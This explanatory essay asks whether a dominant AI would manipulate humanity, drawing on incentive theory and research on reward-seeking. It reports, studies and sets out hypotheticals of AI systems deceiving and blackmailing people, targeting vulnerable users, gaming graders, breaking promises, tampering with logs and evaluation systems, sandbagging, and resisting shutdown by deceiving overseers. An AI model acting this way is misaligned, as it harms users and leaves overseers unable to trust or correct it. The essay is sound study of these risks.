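# Humans as part of an AI's environment: what manipulation of humanity by superintelligence would involve

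## What does it mean for humans to be part of an AI's environment?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that once AI systems are the dominant agents on Earth, people will be one more feature of those systems' surroundings. They think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including social skills, would predict people roughly as an engineer predicts the load on a bridge, and would steer them towards whatever served its goals. In short, they claim that such an AI could manipulate humanity at will. This claim combines a technical usage, in which people are part of an AI's "environment", with a much less defensible forecast about how powerful AI will be and how easily people can be manipulated.

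### Versions of the claim

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. His sixth chapter lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, an AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the actions it favours. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI that was more persuasive than any individual human might not qualify.

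*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book's argument, has a blunter premise: an early superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, "including humans", under its control. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the reading-group guide quotes, objected to the inference from intelligence to power. He argued that brains had already grown far more before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power, and that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

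On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote on X that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. The verb comes from gaming, where it means beating an opponent with a single attack. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that Musk offered no evidence and named no system with such an ability. He also did not make clear whether he meant believing one misleading argument or making a momentous decision against one's own judgement. He had earlier compared future relations between AI and people to those between people and chimpanzees, with humans no longer making the decisions, though Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı* also reported that he thought an age of abundance was the most likely result. Such remarks are evidence of what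 some people in the industry expect, but not evidence that it will happen.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more modest scenario, in which an AI pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend convinces somebody in government that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. Its author doubts that an AI could make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3, or would need to. How far persuasion can go between those two cases is disputed.

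### Agents and environments

The word "environment" comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training an AI by trial and error. The theory divides the world into an agent, which makes choices, and its environment, which is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect and that affects its results. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, chooses an action *a*ₜ and receives a numerical reward *r*ₜ. The action also changes the environment, which changes what the agent observes next. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects a larger total reward, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, over *n* steps.

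This scheme does not distinguish people from things. A wall and a customer are both parts of the environment that affect the system's next observation and reward. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) diagram a system that recommends posts on a website, with the user as a variable. At each time *x*, the user is in some state *s*ₓ, the system picks posts *a*ₓ, and it then collects a reward *r*ₓ. The posts may also change the user's next state. If the system maximises the sum of its rewards, it has an incentive at time *x* to influence the later states *s*ₓ₊ₖ, because some states make later rewards easier to get. Carroll and colleagues stress that the system will not necessarily act on this incentive.

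A chatbot fits the same scheme. Its observation is what the user types, its action is the reply, and during training its reward often comes from human ratings of its replies. (The rewards usually stop when training ends, but the behaviour they shaped remains.) So in the formal sense, people are already part of the environment of every AI that talks to them.

Being part of an AI's environment does not by itself mean that people will be treated as objects. A program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises affects the pupil's beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues observe that it would be useless if it did not. A chatbot is also part of its user's environment, just as two chess opponents or two spouses are part of each other's.

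### Handling people and reasoning with them

That premise concerns how people are treated, and Strawson's (1962) lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*, offers a way to describe this. It distinguishes two attitudes that people take towards one another. In one, the participant attitude, we respond to other people's good or ill will. If somebody steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me cause for resentment. Gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings also belong to this attitude.

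In what Strawson called the objective attitude, one sees the other person as a subject for treatment, someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson wrote that one can talk to such a person, and even negotiate with him, but can at most pretend to reason with him.

The remark about pretending matters for machines that talk fluently, because a superintelligence that took the objective attitude towards people might still offer them reasons. The difference would lie in why it chose those reasons and whether a good reply could change its plans. A doctor coaxing a delirious patient back to bed says whatever works, but when discussing an operation with a lucid patient, the same doctor says what bears on the decision and may cancel the operation because of the patient's reply.

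Humans sometimes take the objective attitude toward one another. Strawson's main cases are young children and severely disturbed adults, but he noted that people can also see normal, mature adults this way, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity. A campaign manager studying undecided voters does something like this. Strawson thought people cannot keep it up for long because their commitment to ordinary relationships is too deep. He based that argument on human nature, so it gives no assurance about an AI. Whether an AI would take the objective attitude is an open question, but it might lack the commitment that stops humans from holding that attitude permanently.

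The objective attitude is not bad in itself. In *The Objective Attitude*, Sommers argues that philosophers have been too pessimistic about it, and that it is compatible with parts of several attitudes they usually contrast with it. A doctor, for example, can take this attitude toward a patient while acting in the patient's interest. The alarming case is an AI that manages people to serve goals they do not share, and has the power to succeed.

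### Four kinds of influence

Influence is a neutral word for any effect on what a person believes, wants, feels or does. Suppose an AI is running a long job on a server that a technician is due to switch off at six o'clock. The AI wants her to leave it on, in the sense that it can better achieve its objective if the server stays on, and it plans accordingly. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in much the same way, and say they are making no claim about an AI's moral status. The AI could try to influence the technician in at least four ways.

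| Kind of influence | Working definition | What the AI does about the server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Influence through reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject | Shows her that the backup is incomplete and points her to the log, where she can check |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by getting round a person's judgement, usually without their knowing how | Raises the matter five minutes before her shift ends, knowing that she puts off decisions when tired, and adds some true stories about engineers who lost their jobs over a shutdown |
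| Deception | Causing a false belief in order to gain by it | Tells her, falsely, that her manager has cancelled the shutdown |
| Coercion | Influence through threats that make refusal too costly | Threatens to publish her private messages if she touches the switch |

Carroll and colleagues sort most of these cases by what the person knows and accepts. Someone who is aware of the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Manipulation requires some covertness, but it is hard to say how much. The technician, for example, may know that she is talking to an AI, and even that it has a stake in the server, without knowing why the message came when it did.

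They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't require falsehood. Their example is someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. The stories about sacked engineers work the same way. A colleague who checked the AI's messages for accuracy would catch the invented cancellation but approve the stories.

Coercion leaves the victim's judgement intact. A technician who gives in to blackmail may be reasoning well about bad options, and she knows she is being blackmailed. Chatbots have already made threats of this kind. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reminded Mounk that Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had threatened a reporter with blackmail and ruin. A threat is coercion in the full sense only if refusing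 would actually leave the person worse off, which the threat alone does not establish.

Philosophers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Graphic images of the dangers of smoking, for example, add no new information and work on the viewer's feelings, yet they are not clearly manipulative. The definitions are still clear enough to distinguish the message about the backup from the message timed to reach a tired woman at the end of her shift.

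### What "dominant" means

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a key training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, defined an AI takeover in the first of his three Hinton Lectures, in Toronto on 9 November 2026. He described it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who then wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A dominant AI is therefore an AI or group of AIs whose goals determine what happens and which people can no longer overrule.

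Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years high. He thought the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he hoped they would not go that fast. He said he had no quantitative model behind this estimate. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and had described those figures, too, as personal judgements. The definition is useful even to readers who disagree with these odds.

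It also leaves open how an AI would become dominant. The introduction to the published lectures lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as advantages that Christiano sees AIs having over humanity. BetaKit's report on the second lecture, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), likewise puts manipulation campaigns alongside cyberattacks and the seizure of infrastructure. An AI could in principle become dominant without changing anyone's mind. In Bostrom's gorilla example, humans settle the gorillas' fate by clearing forests or protecting them, and hardly at all by influencing what gorillas believe. A dominant AI might neglect people in the same way. Conversely, a recommender system that nobody would call dominant can shift its users' moods and preferences.

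### Four claims inside "at will"

"A dominant AI would manipulate people at will" combines four claims: the AI would have a motive, it would have the means, people would not notice, and they could not resist. The technician's evening shows how each claim could be false.

The AI has no motive to manipulate the technician if it can move its job to another machine, or if its goals include leaving the decision to her. The means it needs are a channel to reach her and a good enough forecast of how she will react. To steer humanity, an AI would need both for very large numbers of people, who also react to one another. Concealment fails if she, or anyone who reads the messages afterwards, sees what the AI was doing. Irresistibility is the most demanding of the four conditions. It implies that the technician would leave the server on even if she had been warned, could consult a colleague, and worked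 under a rule that two people must approve any change of plan.

The probability that all four claims are true can be no higher than that of the least probable one, but the claims are not independent. An AI that can predict people well enough to steer them can presumably predict what would make them suspicious, so evidence for the claim about means is also some evidence for the claim about concealment. Manipulation may also remain a danger if one of the claims is false. For example, it may work without concealment, just as a gambler who knows exactly how a slot machine works can keep playing it.

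"At will" can also mean many things. On the strongest reading, the AI can manipulate anyone, on any matter, at any time. To keep its server running, it needs to manipulate only one tired person on one evening. Or suppose a hundred technicians could each do what the AI needs, and its chance of success with each is only 2%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one technician gives way is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the AI should expect dozens of refusals along the way, and anyone who refuses might report it. An AI with such modest powers would therefore depend on concealment far more than one that nobody could refuse.

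## Why would an AI manipulate people if nobody asked it to?

Nobody told the AI in the server example to manipulate the technician. Its job needed the server, and the server would stay on only if she left it alone, so her decision affected the AI's results. Most arguments that an AI would manipulate people unprompted follow similar reasoning. They require only that the AI have an objective that people's beliefs and choices can help or hinder, so they apply even if the developer doesn't want a manipulator and the AI doesn't hate people.

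*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find such chains in a diagram of an AI's situation before anyone has built the AI.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

The drawing is a causal influence diagram. It has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for utility (the quantity the agent maximises, which for a trained system is its reward), and others for everything else that matters, such as a user's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second. An arrow into the decision node means the agent knows the value of the first node when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

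One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a post recommender like the one that Carroll and colleagues drew, with clicks as its reward. It consults a model of the user's opinions when it picks posts. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, but they can also change her opinions and so affect what she clicks. That gives a second route from the decision to the reward:

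posts → changed opinions → clicks

The designers never wanted the system to manipulate users, but doing so increases its reward. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could get more reward by first showing her posts that stir up strong feelings.

An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence something because doing so helps the agent reach its objective. The exact definition uses a counterfactual. Suppose the agent has observed *c* and made its decision. Let *X*(*d*) be the value that some variable *X* would have taken if the agent had chosen *d* instead. Now keep the agent's actual decision, change only *X* to *X*(*d*), and write *U*[*X*(*d*)] for the utility that results. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, under every optimal policy,

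E(*U*[*X*(*d*)] | *c*) ≠ E(*U* | *c*)

where E is the expected value and a policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the agent observes. In words, the agent's choice would still matter even if it could affect the outcome only by way of *X*.

In a small version of the example, the system shows either political or apolitical posts. Suppose that political posts leave the reader angry, that apolitical posts leave her calm, and that her chance of clicking is as follows (these percentages are invented):

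| | Reader is calm | Reader is angry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apolitical posts | 10% | 12% |
| Political posts | 8% | 20% |

Only two of the four cells can occur. Apolitical posts produce a calm reader and a 10% click rate, while political posts produce an angry reader and a 20% click rate, so a system that maximises clicks shows political posts. We can test for the incentive by supposing that the reader sees political posts but has the opinions she would have had after apolitical ones. Her chance of clicking then drops from 20% to 8%, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. In this case, it shows her political posts only because they make her angry, since a calm reader would click on them less than on apolitical posts.

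Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive on *X* if and only if an unbroken chain of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to utility. If no chain runs from the decision to *X*, no choice can change *X*. If no chain runs from *X* to utility, changing *X* makes no difference to utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal and there is no incentive. When the full chain exists, they show how to construct at least one set of numbers that produces the incentive. Other numbers may not produce it, so a diagram can admit an incentive without having one. If calm and angry readers clicked equally often, for example, the same diagram would contain no incentive to make anyone angry. The method also can't measure how strong an incentive is, and it works only if somebody knows which arrows to draw.

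The definition leaves out side effects. A navigation app may make drivers worse at reading maps, but if their map-reading doesn't affect the app's score, the app has no incentive to cause the decline. The definition also leaves out variables that would be useful to control but that the agent can't influence. A recommender might earn more from users who arrived angry, but it can't change the opinions they arrive with.

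That last exclusion depends on what the system can do. If its developers also let it send emails, its decisions may start to affect people's opinions before they open the website, which adds an arrow to the diagram. An AI that gains new ways to reach people can therefore gain new incentives to influence them even if its objective stays the same, though what people can offer it also changes as its power grows.

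When a chatbot is trained on human ratings, its answer affects the rater's impression, which affects the reward. An accurate answer can improve that impression, but so can a confident error that the rater fails to catch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has hypothesised that an advanced AI would try to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

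### Removing the incentive, and what it costs

Developers can sometimes remove the incentive to manipulate by changing the objective. In the recommender example, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing actual clicks with the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing her opinions then has no effect on the reward. If she arrives calm, the predicted click rate is 10% for apolitical posts and 8% for political ones, so the system shows her apolitical posts. It still has an incentive to find posts she would like, because they raise predicted clicks.

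The company loses clicks, getting 10% in this example instead of 20%. It also needs a second model that predicts how the original user would respond, but ordinary click records already contain the effects of earlier posts. Someone may click on an angry post on Friday because of what she read on Monday. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the second model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered it on its own. A website that shows a continuous stream of posts may have little data of that kind.

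Even a perfect version of this redesign removes only the system's reason to change the user's opinions. Posts that suit her original preferences may still make her angrier, a side effect the system neither seeks nor avoids. The redesign also treats her original opinions as the standard, which is awkward if she later has good reasons to change her mind.

In *The loss of control of AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Cohen (2026) expects the same kind of trade-off for much more capable systems. He argues that an AI trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it is confident it can, which requires blocking human control. His possible remedies include training an AI to imitate humans and making it myopic, so that it pursues only near-term rewards. These remedies seem to make the system less capable, so Cohen thinks countries will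 have to coordinate to prevent a race to the bottom.

### From incentives to behaviour

Instrumental control incentives are defined for optimal policies, and real systems are not optimal. Krueger and colleagues studied this gap in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by learning more about its users, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and they warn that a different learning algorithm or training regime can reveal it. So if a recommender has never manipulated anyone, the reason may be how its developers trained it, not its objective. A company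 that switched to a better training method could get a manipulative system without changing what it rewards.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) studied what happens when training does bring out the incentive to manipulate. They used reinforcement learning to train large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled practical chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. In one version, only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, and the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

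Manipulating only vulnerable users would earn a model better ratings than manipulating everybody or nobody. In a thousand conversations, about 20 would be with vulnerable users, and a model that manipulated only those users would gain their extra approval without risking bad ratings from the other 980. Selective manipulation is also harder to catch. If a developer read 50 conversations picked at random, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none involved a vulnerable user.

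The users in this experiment were simulated, so the researchers decided how susceptible to manipulation those users were. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many real people would give a thumbs-up to an AI that was manipulating them. But they show that a model can learn to manipulate people without anybody asking it to, even when manipulation would backfire in nearly all of its conversations.

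Companies have trained commercial chatbots on a similar signal, the ratings of human graders. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (*TIME*, November 2026), Harry Booth describes the mixed results of this technique, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It made chatbots much better-mannered and less prone to racist and misogynistic answers, but it can also make them pathologically agreeable, so that they sometimes indulge and reinforce users' delusions. No developer wanted this, but if graders like it when a model agrees with them, the model can earn reward by agreeing even when they are wrong.

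Flattery is a mild form of manipulation, and sometimes it isn't manipulation at all. A user who enjoys a compliment but knows that the chatbot compliments everybody can still judge for herself. Flattery becomes manipulation when it gets her to accept a business plan or a diagnosis that she would otherwise have questioned.

### Models that track the grader

Flattery could also be just a habit. A model can learn to praise people without understanding that its answers are rated. A model that understood how its work was scored, and aimed for a high score, would be more worrying because it could come up with new ways to get one. If the score depended on a person, some of those ways would involve manipulating that person.

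Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure whether models do this. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process, usually automatic, that scores the model's work. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. A model can cheat out of habit without thinking about the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it thinks that will earn a high score.

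This is what makes reward-seeking hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about its score does the same things as a model that cares about the developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers some feature *f* (for example, a particular way of writing loops in a program) and that the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often *f* appeared:

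grader gap = (rate of *f* if the grader prefers *f* and the developer prefers the opposite) − (rate of *f* if the developer prefers *f* and the grader prefers the opposite)

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The experiment needed both copies because a model that reads a lot about a coding style might start using it for that reason alone. The prompt didn't simply state the grader's preference, since a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

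They applied this method to several snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken while it was learning to solve tasks, before any safety training. On three matters of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to anyone with a preference.

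In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise, out of about 300 in each condition.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
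| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% matters as much as the 87%, because a model that had merely become dishonest would have broken its promise under both beliefs. The late snapshot reliably kept its word when it thought honesty would score well, so a developer who tested it under those conditions would have concluded that it was trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model suffered negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

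Training a model to cheat also made it more reward-seeking. On one coding-style measure, an openly available model called gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 33 points, and a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86. A second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account for OpenAI's blog, includes a simpler case. A user asked a late o3 snapshot for a random odd number, but a stray piece of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. (The researchers hand-picked this example.)

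These results have limits. The snapshots had no safety training, so they weren't the model the public used, and the strength of the trend varied across sets of tasks. The supervisor who received the promise was fictional. Højmark and colleagues also stress that reward-seeking depends on context, and that a model may reason about graders during a coding task but not in ordinary conversation. Still, the results are evidence that training can lead a model to take the score into account, rather than only shaping its behaviour through the score. For such a model, people who affect the score matter in the same way that the restricted tool did.

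### People as obstacles

Christiano based much of his first Hinton lecture on this kind of evidence. According to the introduction to the published version, he argues that today's training makes models seek high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. His main example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing cheated to improve their results. According to Infobae, they altered logs, attacked the software platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to the system that ran their evaluation. Altering a log deceives whoever reads it, but the agents mostly attacked computers.

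Christiano's argument about people extrapolates from this. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) reconstructs it in steps. An agent that has broken a rule benefits from hiding the fact, and then from making it harder to discover. The oversight system then becomes an obstacle, and finally so does the person who can switch the agent off. The agent never has to regard that person as an enemy. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's view that such an AI would prefer everything humans rely on to have been hacked or manipulated, or humans to be distracted, or fewer of them to be paying attention.

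In terms of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, the agent's actions affect the overseer's attention, which affects the reward. I see no flaw in the logic, but the last steps haven't been observed. The introduction to Christiano's lectures itself says that the July agents, unlike agents attempting a takeover, did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim at full control. Christiano told reporters in October that such incidents had so far caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026). He worries about what the same failure would look like in a far more powerful system.

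Christiano's fears depend partly on whether models carry a desire for high scores from training into the real world, as he expects them to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's alarm, lists some milder possibilities in his newsletter, thezvi. An AI might lose interest in control once it has its reward, or it might hold back because of the risks. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it. Højmark and colleagues are less sure what to expect, because a reward-seeking model with no grader has nothing to aim for, and its training gives little indication of what it would do instead.

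Another argument applies even if the model doesn't care about its score. Mindermann et al. (2022, revised 2025) argue that models could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward, but could also acquire other goals during training and keep pursuing them in new situations. Such a model would have a reason to please the people who can retrain it, since doing so would protect its goals. It would lose that reason once those people could no longer interfere.

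Some AI systems have already done things to people that nobody asked for. Sydney's threats against a reporter are an early case. Booth reports a more recent one, in which a model sent police a fabricated tip about a homicide. He attributes this, like several cases of hacking, to models trying to maximise their scores on tests. If he is right, the case illustrates the problem well, because the police mattered to the model only as part of a task. The false report was still deception, and it went to real people who had never agreed to take part in a test. Højmark and colleagues cite a case documented by Anthropic, in which its Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then planned around what a person might think, deliberately handing in a worse solution than it could have on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone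 checks".

### Are these behaviours artefacts?

A sceptic can reply that researchers find bad behaviour because they create situations that encourage it. Even Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, told Mounk that AIs had tried to avoid shutdown in "somewhat contrived lab conditions". In the promise experiment, the researchers made the restricted tool indispensable and then trained the model on many documents about graders who reward success, a combination few office assistants will ever face.

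Models can also tell when they are being tested, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Such results therefore can't be taken at face value, but this doesn't particularly favour the sceptic. A model that suspects a test might misbehave because the scenario seems to call for it, or it might behave better than usual. Højmark and colleagues give examples of better behaviour, including one in which a model says it should do what the user wants because graders will reward that.

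There is some evidence that specific bad habits can spread into broader bad behaviour under realistic training, not only in toy experiments. The AI researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours about work at Anthropic in which researchers trained a Claude model using essentially the company's standard method for teaching models to write code. The model learned a very specific bad behaviour, then developed a range of other worrying behaviours that had not been part of its training. This doesn't establish that models trained this way will manipulate their users.

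The other sceptical reply is that these systems are just following instructions too zealously. A model that breaks a promise to finish a task would then be like an intern who forges a signature to meet a deadline. The model overestimates how much finishing matters, but it isn't pursuing a goal of its own. I think this is plausible for many incidents, including some of those that sound worst, but it doesn't fit the promise experiment very well. Both copies of the late snapshot had the same task and instructions, and they differed only in what they believed about the grader's and the developer's preferences. If zeal for the task explained the broken promises, both copies should have broken the promise at similar rates, and they didn't. Excessive obedience also doesn't explain why a user who asked for an odd number got 4.

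Booth describes another case that doesn't fit. The start-up Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire says it can sharply reduce such cheating by also rewarding how a model reaches its answer, which it judges using signals from inside the model. In early tests, the method could also make models less likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. But Goodfire has so far tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

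An AI that times its message for when the technician is tired has still manipulated her, even if it did so because it took its instructions too seriously. The reason matters more for deciding how to prevent this. Clearer instructions could fix an overzealous model, but a reward-seeking one would follow them only where it expected somebody to check.

### Incentives and intentions

An agent's situation can give it an incentive to do something it has no intention of doing. Cashiers who handle banknotes all day have an incentive to steal, but most don't intend to. Likewise, a diagram with a chain through "user's opinions" may show that an AI has an incentive to change those opinions, but it doesn't establish that any particular system is trying to.

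Everitt and colleagues compare their concept with a stricter one from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, who count an effect as intended only if it determines what the agent does. The invented click rates above illustrate the difference. Angry readers clicked on political posts 20% of the time, while calm readers clicked on political posts 8% of the time and apolitical ones 10% of the time. If political posts stopped making people angry, the system would switch to apolitical ones, so the anger was intended in the stricter sense. Now suppose calm readers clicked on political posts 15% of the time. The system would still have an incentive to make them angry, because that would raise the rate to 20%. But it would show political posts even if they didn't make anyone angry, because 15% is more than 10%, so the anger would not be intended.

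This suggests a way to test for intention without settling whether machines have minds. The test is to remove the effect on the person, or the AI's belief in it, and see whether the AI acts differently. Højmark and colleagues ran a version of this test for graders, and the late o3 snapshot's behaviour changed drastically. I don't know of an equally clean experiment on whether a model's treatment of real people depends on what it expects to gain from changing their minds.

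Williams and Carroll's experiment comes closest to showing that models manipulate people for the effect on them. Their models manipulated the users on whom manipulation worked and treated the others properly, as one would expect if that effect was the reason for the behaviour. But training may simply have given the models a reflex triggered by certain signs of vulnerability, without any representation of what the manipulation was for. Vulnerable users would be no better off, but the two explanations predict different behaviour from more capable systems. A reflex should mostly stay limited to the tactics and kinds of people that training happened to reward, whereas a model that represented why manipulation was rewarded could use it on new people and in ways it was never trained to use.

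## What would an AI want from people, before and after it became dominant?

The technician in the server example mattered to the AI only because she controlled a switch. What an AI could gain by manipulating people depends on what those people control, and people would control far less once an AI became dominant.

### What people control now

At present people control nearly everything an AI runs on. They own the data centres and power stations and do the physical work that keeps them going. They have the money to buy more machines and the legal authority to permit or ban them. They can also switch a system off or retrain it to pursue different goals.

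In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a test for when AIs would stop depending on people. The test is whether a population of AIs could keep maintaining itself and growing if a plague killed everybody. It would need to already have mines, factories and chip plants, and robots to run them. An AI could outdo every human at desk work and still fail. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks AIs could plausibly pass within five to ten years.

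Before it became dominant, a misaligned AI would need people's help, but it would not always have to manipulate them to get it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions payment, hacking, blackmail and deals with political leaders as well as covert influence. The alternatives to manipulation depend on what the AI wants.

| What people control | Ways to get it without manipulation | When manipulation might work better |
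| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers and power | Rent them, or break into them | The owner would refuse if they knew what the AI was running |
| Money | Sell useful work, or steal from cryptocurrency wallets | Investors would back out if they knew the AI's plans |
| Legal authority | Argue honestly for a permit, or offer officials something they want | The decision would help the AI at the public's expense |
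| Physical work | Pay contractors, or use robots | The workers would object to what they were building |
| Shutdown and retraining | Do good work, argue for staying on, or copy itself to other machines | An honest account of its goals would get it shut down |

Payment is often the easiest method. A company that rents out servers already wants customers, so the AI would not have to change anyone's mind, and the company would have a reason to keep providing the service. But payments leave records, and they don't work on people who object to the purpose. Threats can work on people who won't take money, but they give the victim a strong reason to tell somebody. Honest argument is the safest method, because an agreement based on true reasons will hold up if people check them, but it works only when the facts support what the AI wants.

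Manipulation takes little effort per attempt, because one system can talk to many people at once, and it can succeed where an honest request would fail. It is also less dependable. Bengio and colleagues point out that some people are harder to persuade than others, so an attempt can leak part of the plan. They suggest that an AI might first build someone's trust, or only nudge a person who is already choosing between two options. In a rigid hierarchy, it might need to win over only the leaders. Their example of this is partly a trade, because a dictator helps the AI in exchange for technological or political advantages.

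A misaligned AI would find it hardest to do without manipulation when trying to avoid being shut down. It could rent servers without revealing its goals, since server companies seldom ask what their customers are calculating. But the people who decide whether to shut it down want to know its goals, and the truth would give them a good reason to do it. So an AI might deceive its overseers about its goals and deal honestly with everyone else. It could do this without planning to take over the world. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists deceiving or manipulating humans among the more moderate forms of problematic power-seeking, along with interfering with shutdown.

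### If it no longer needed anything

These reasons mostly disappear if AIs become self-sufficient and nobody can overrule them. Manipulating people takes some effort, and a dominant AI could instead ignore them, fence them out or kill them. The motive to manipulate is therefore strongest while an AI still depends on people, and it may be largely gone by the time the AI can do as it likes. This weakens the claim that a dominant AI would manipulate humanity at will.

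A dispute about human extinction also depends on whether the AI is already dominant. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied how an AI might kill everyone. He concluded in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could demand that part of the population kill the rest, or have a few people make weapons for a bogus reason, and that it would be in no hurry. Vermeer's AI has to persuade people because it starts without power, while the Observatory's AI starts with power and can mostly give orders,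 though giving a bogus reason is still deception.

An AI that could do without people might also leave them behind. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers AIs that build their own industry in space. This could weaken their reasons for near-term conflict on Earth, but the paper treats control over reward as a separate motive for conflict, one that more physical resources would not satisfy.

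### An agent that controls its own reward

Bengio and colleagues illustrate that motive with a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by giving it fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly and realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, it no longer has a reason to do tricks.

For an AI, the fish is a number in a computer's memory. The argument goes like this:

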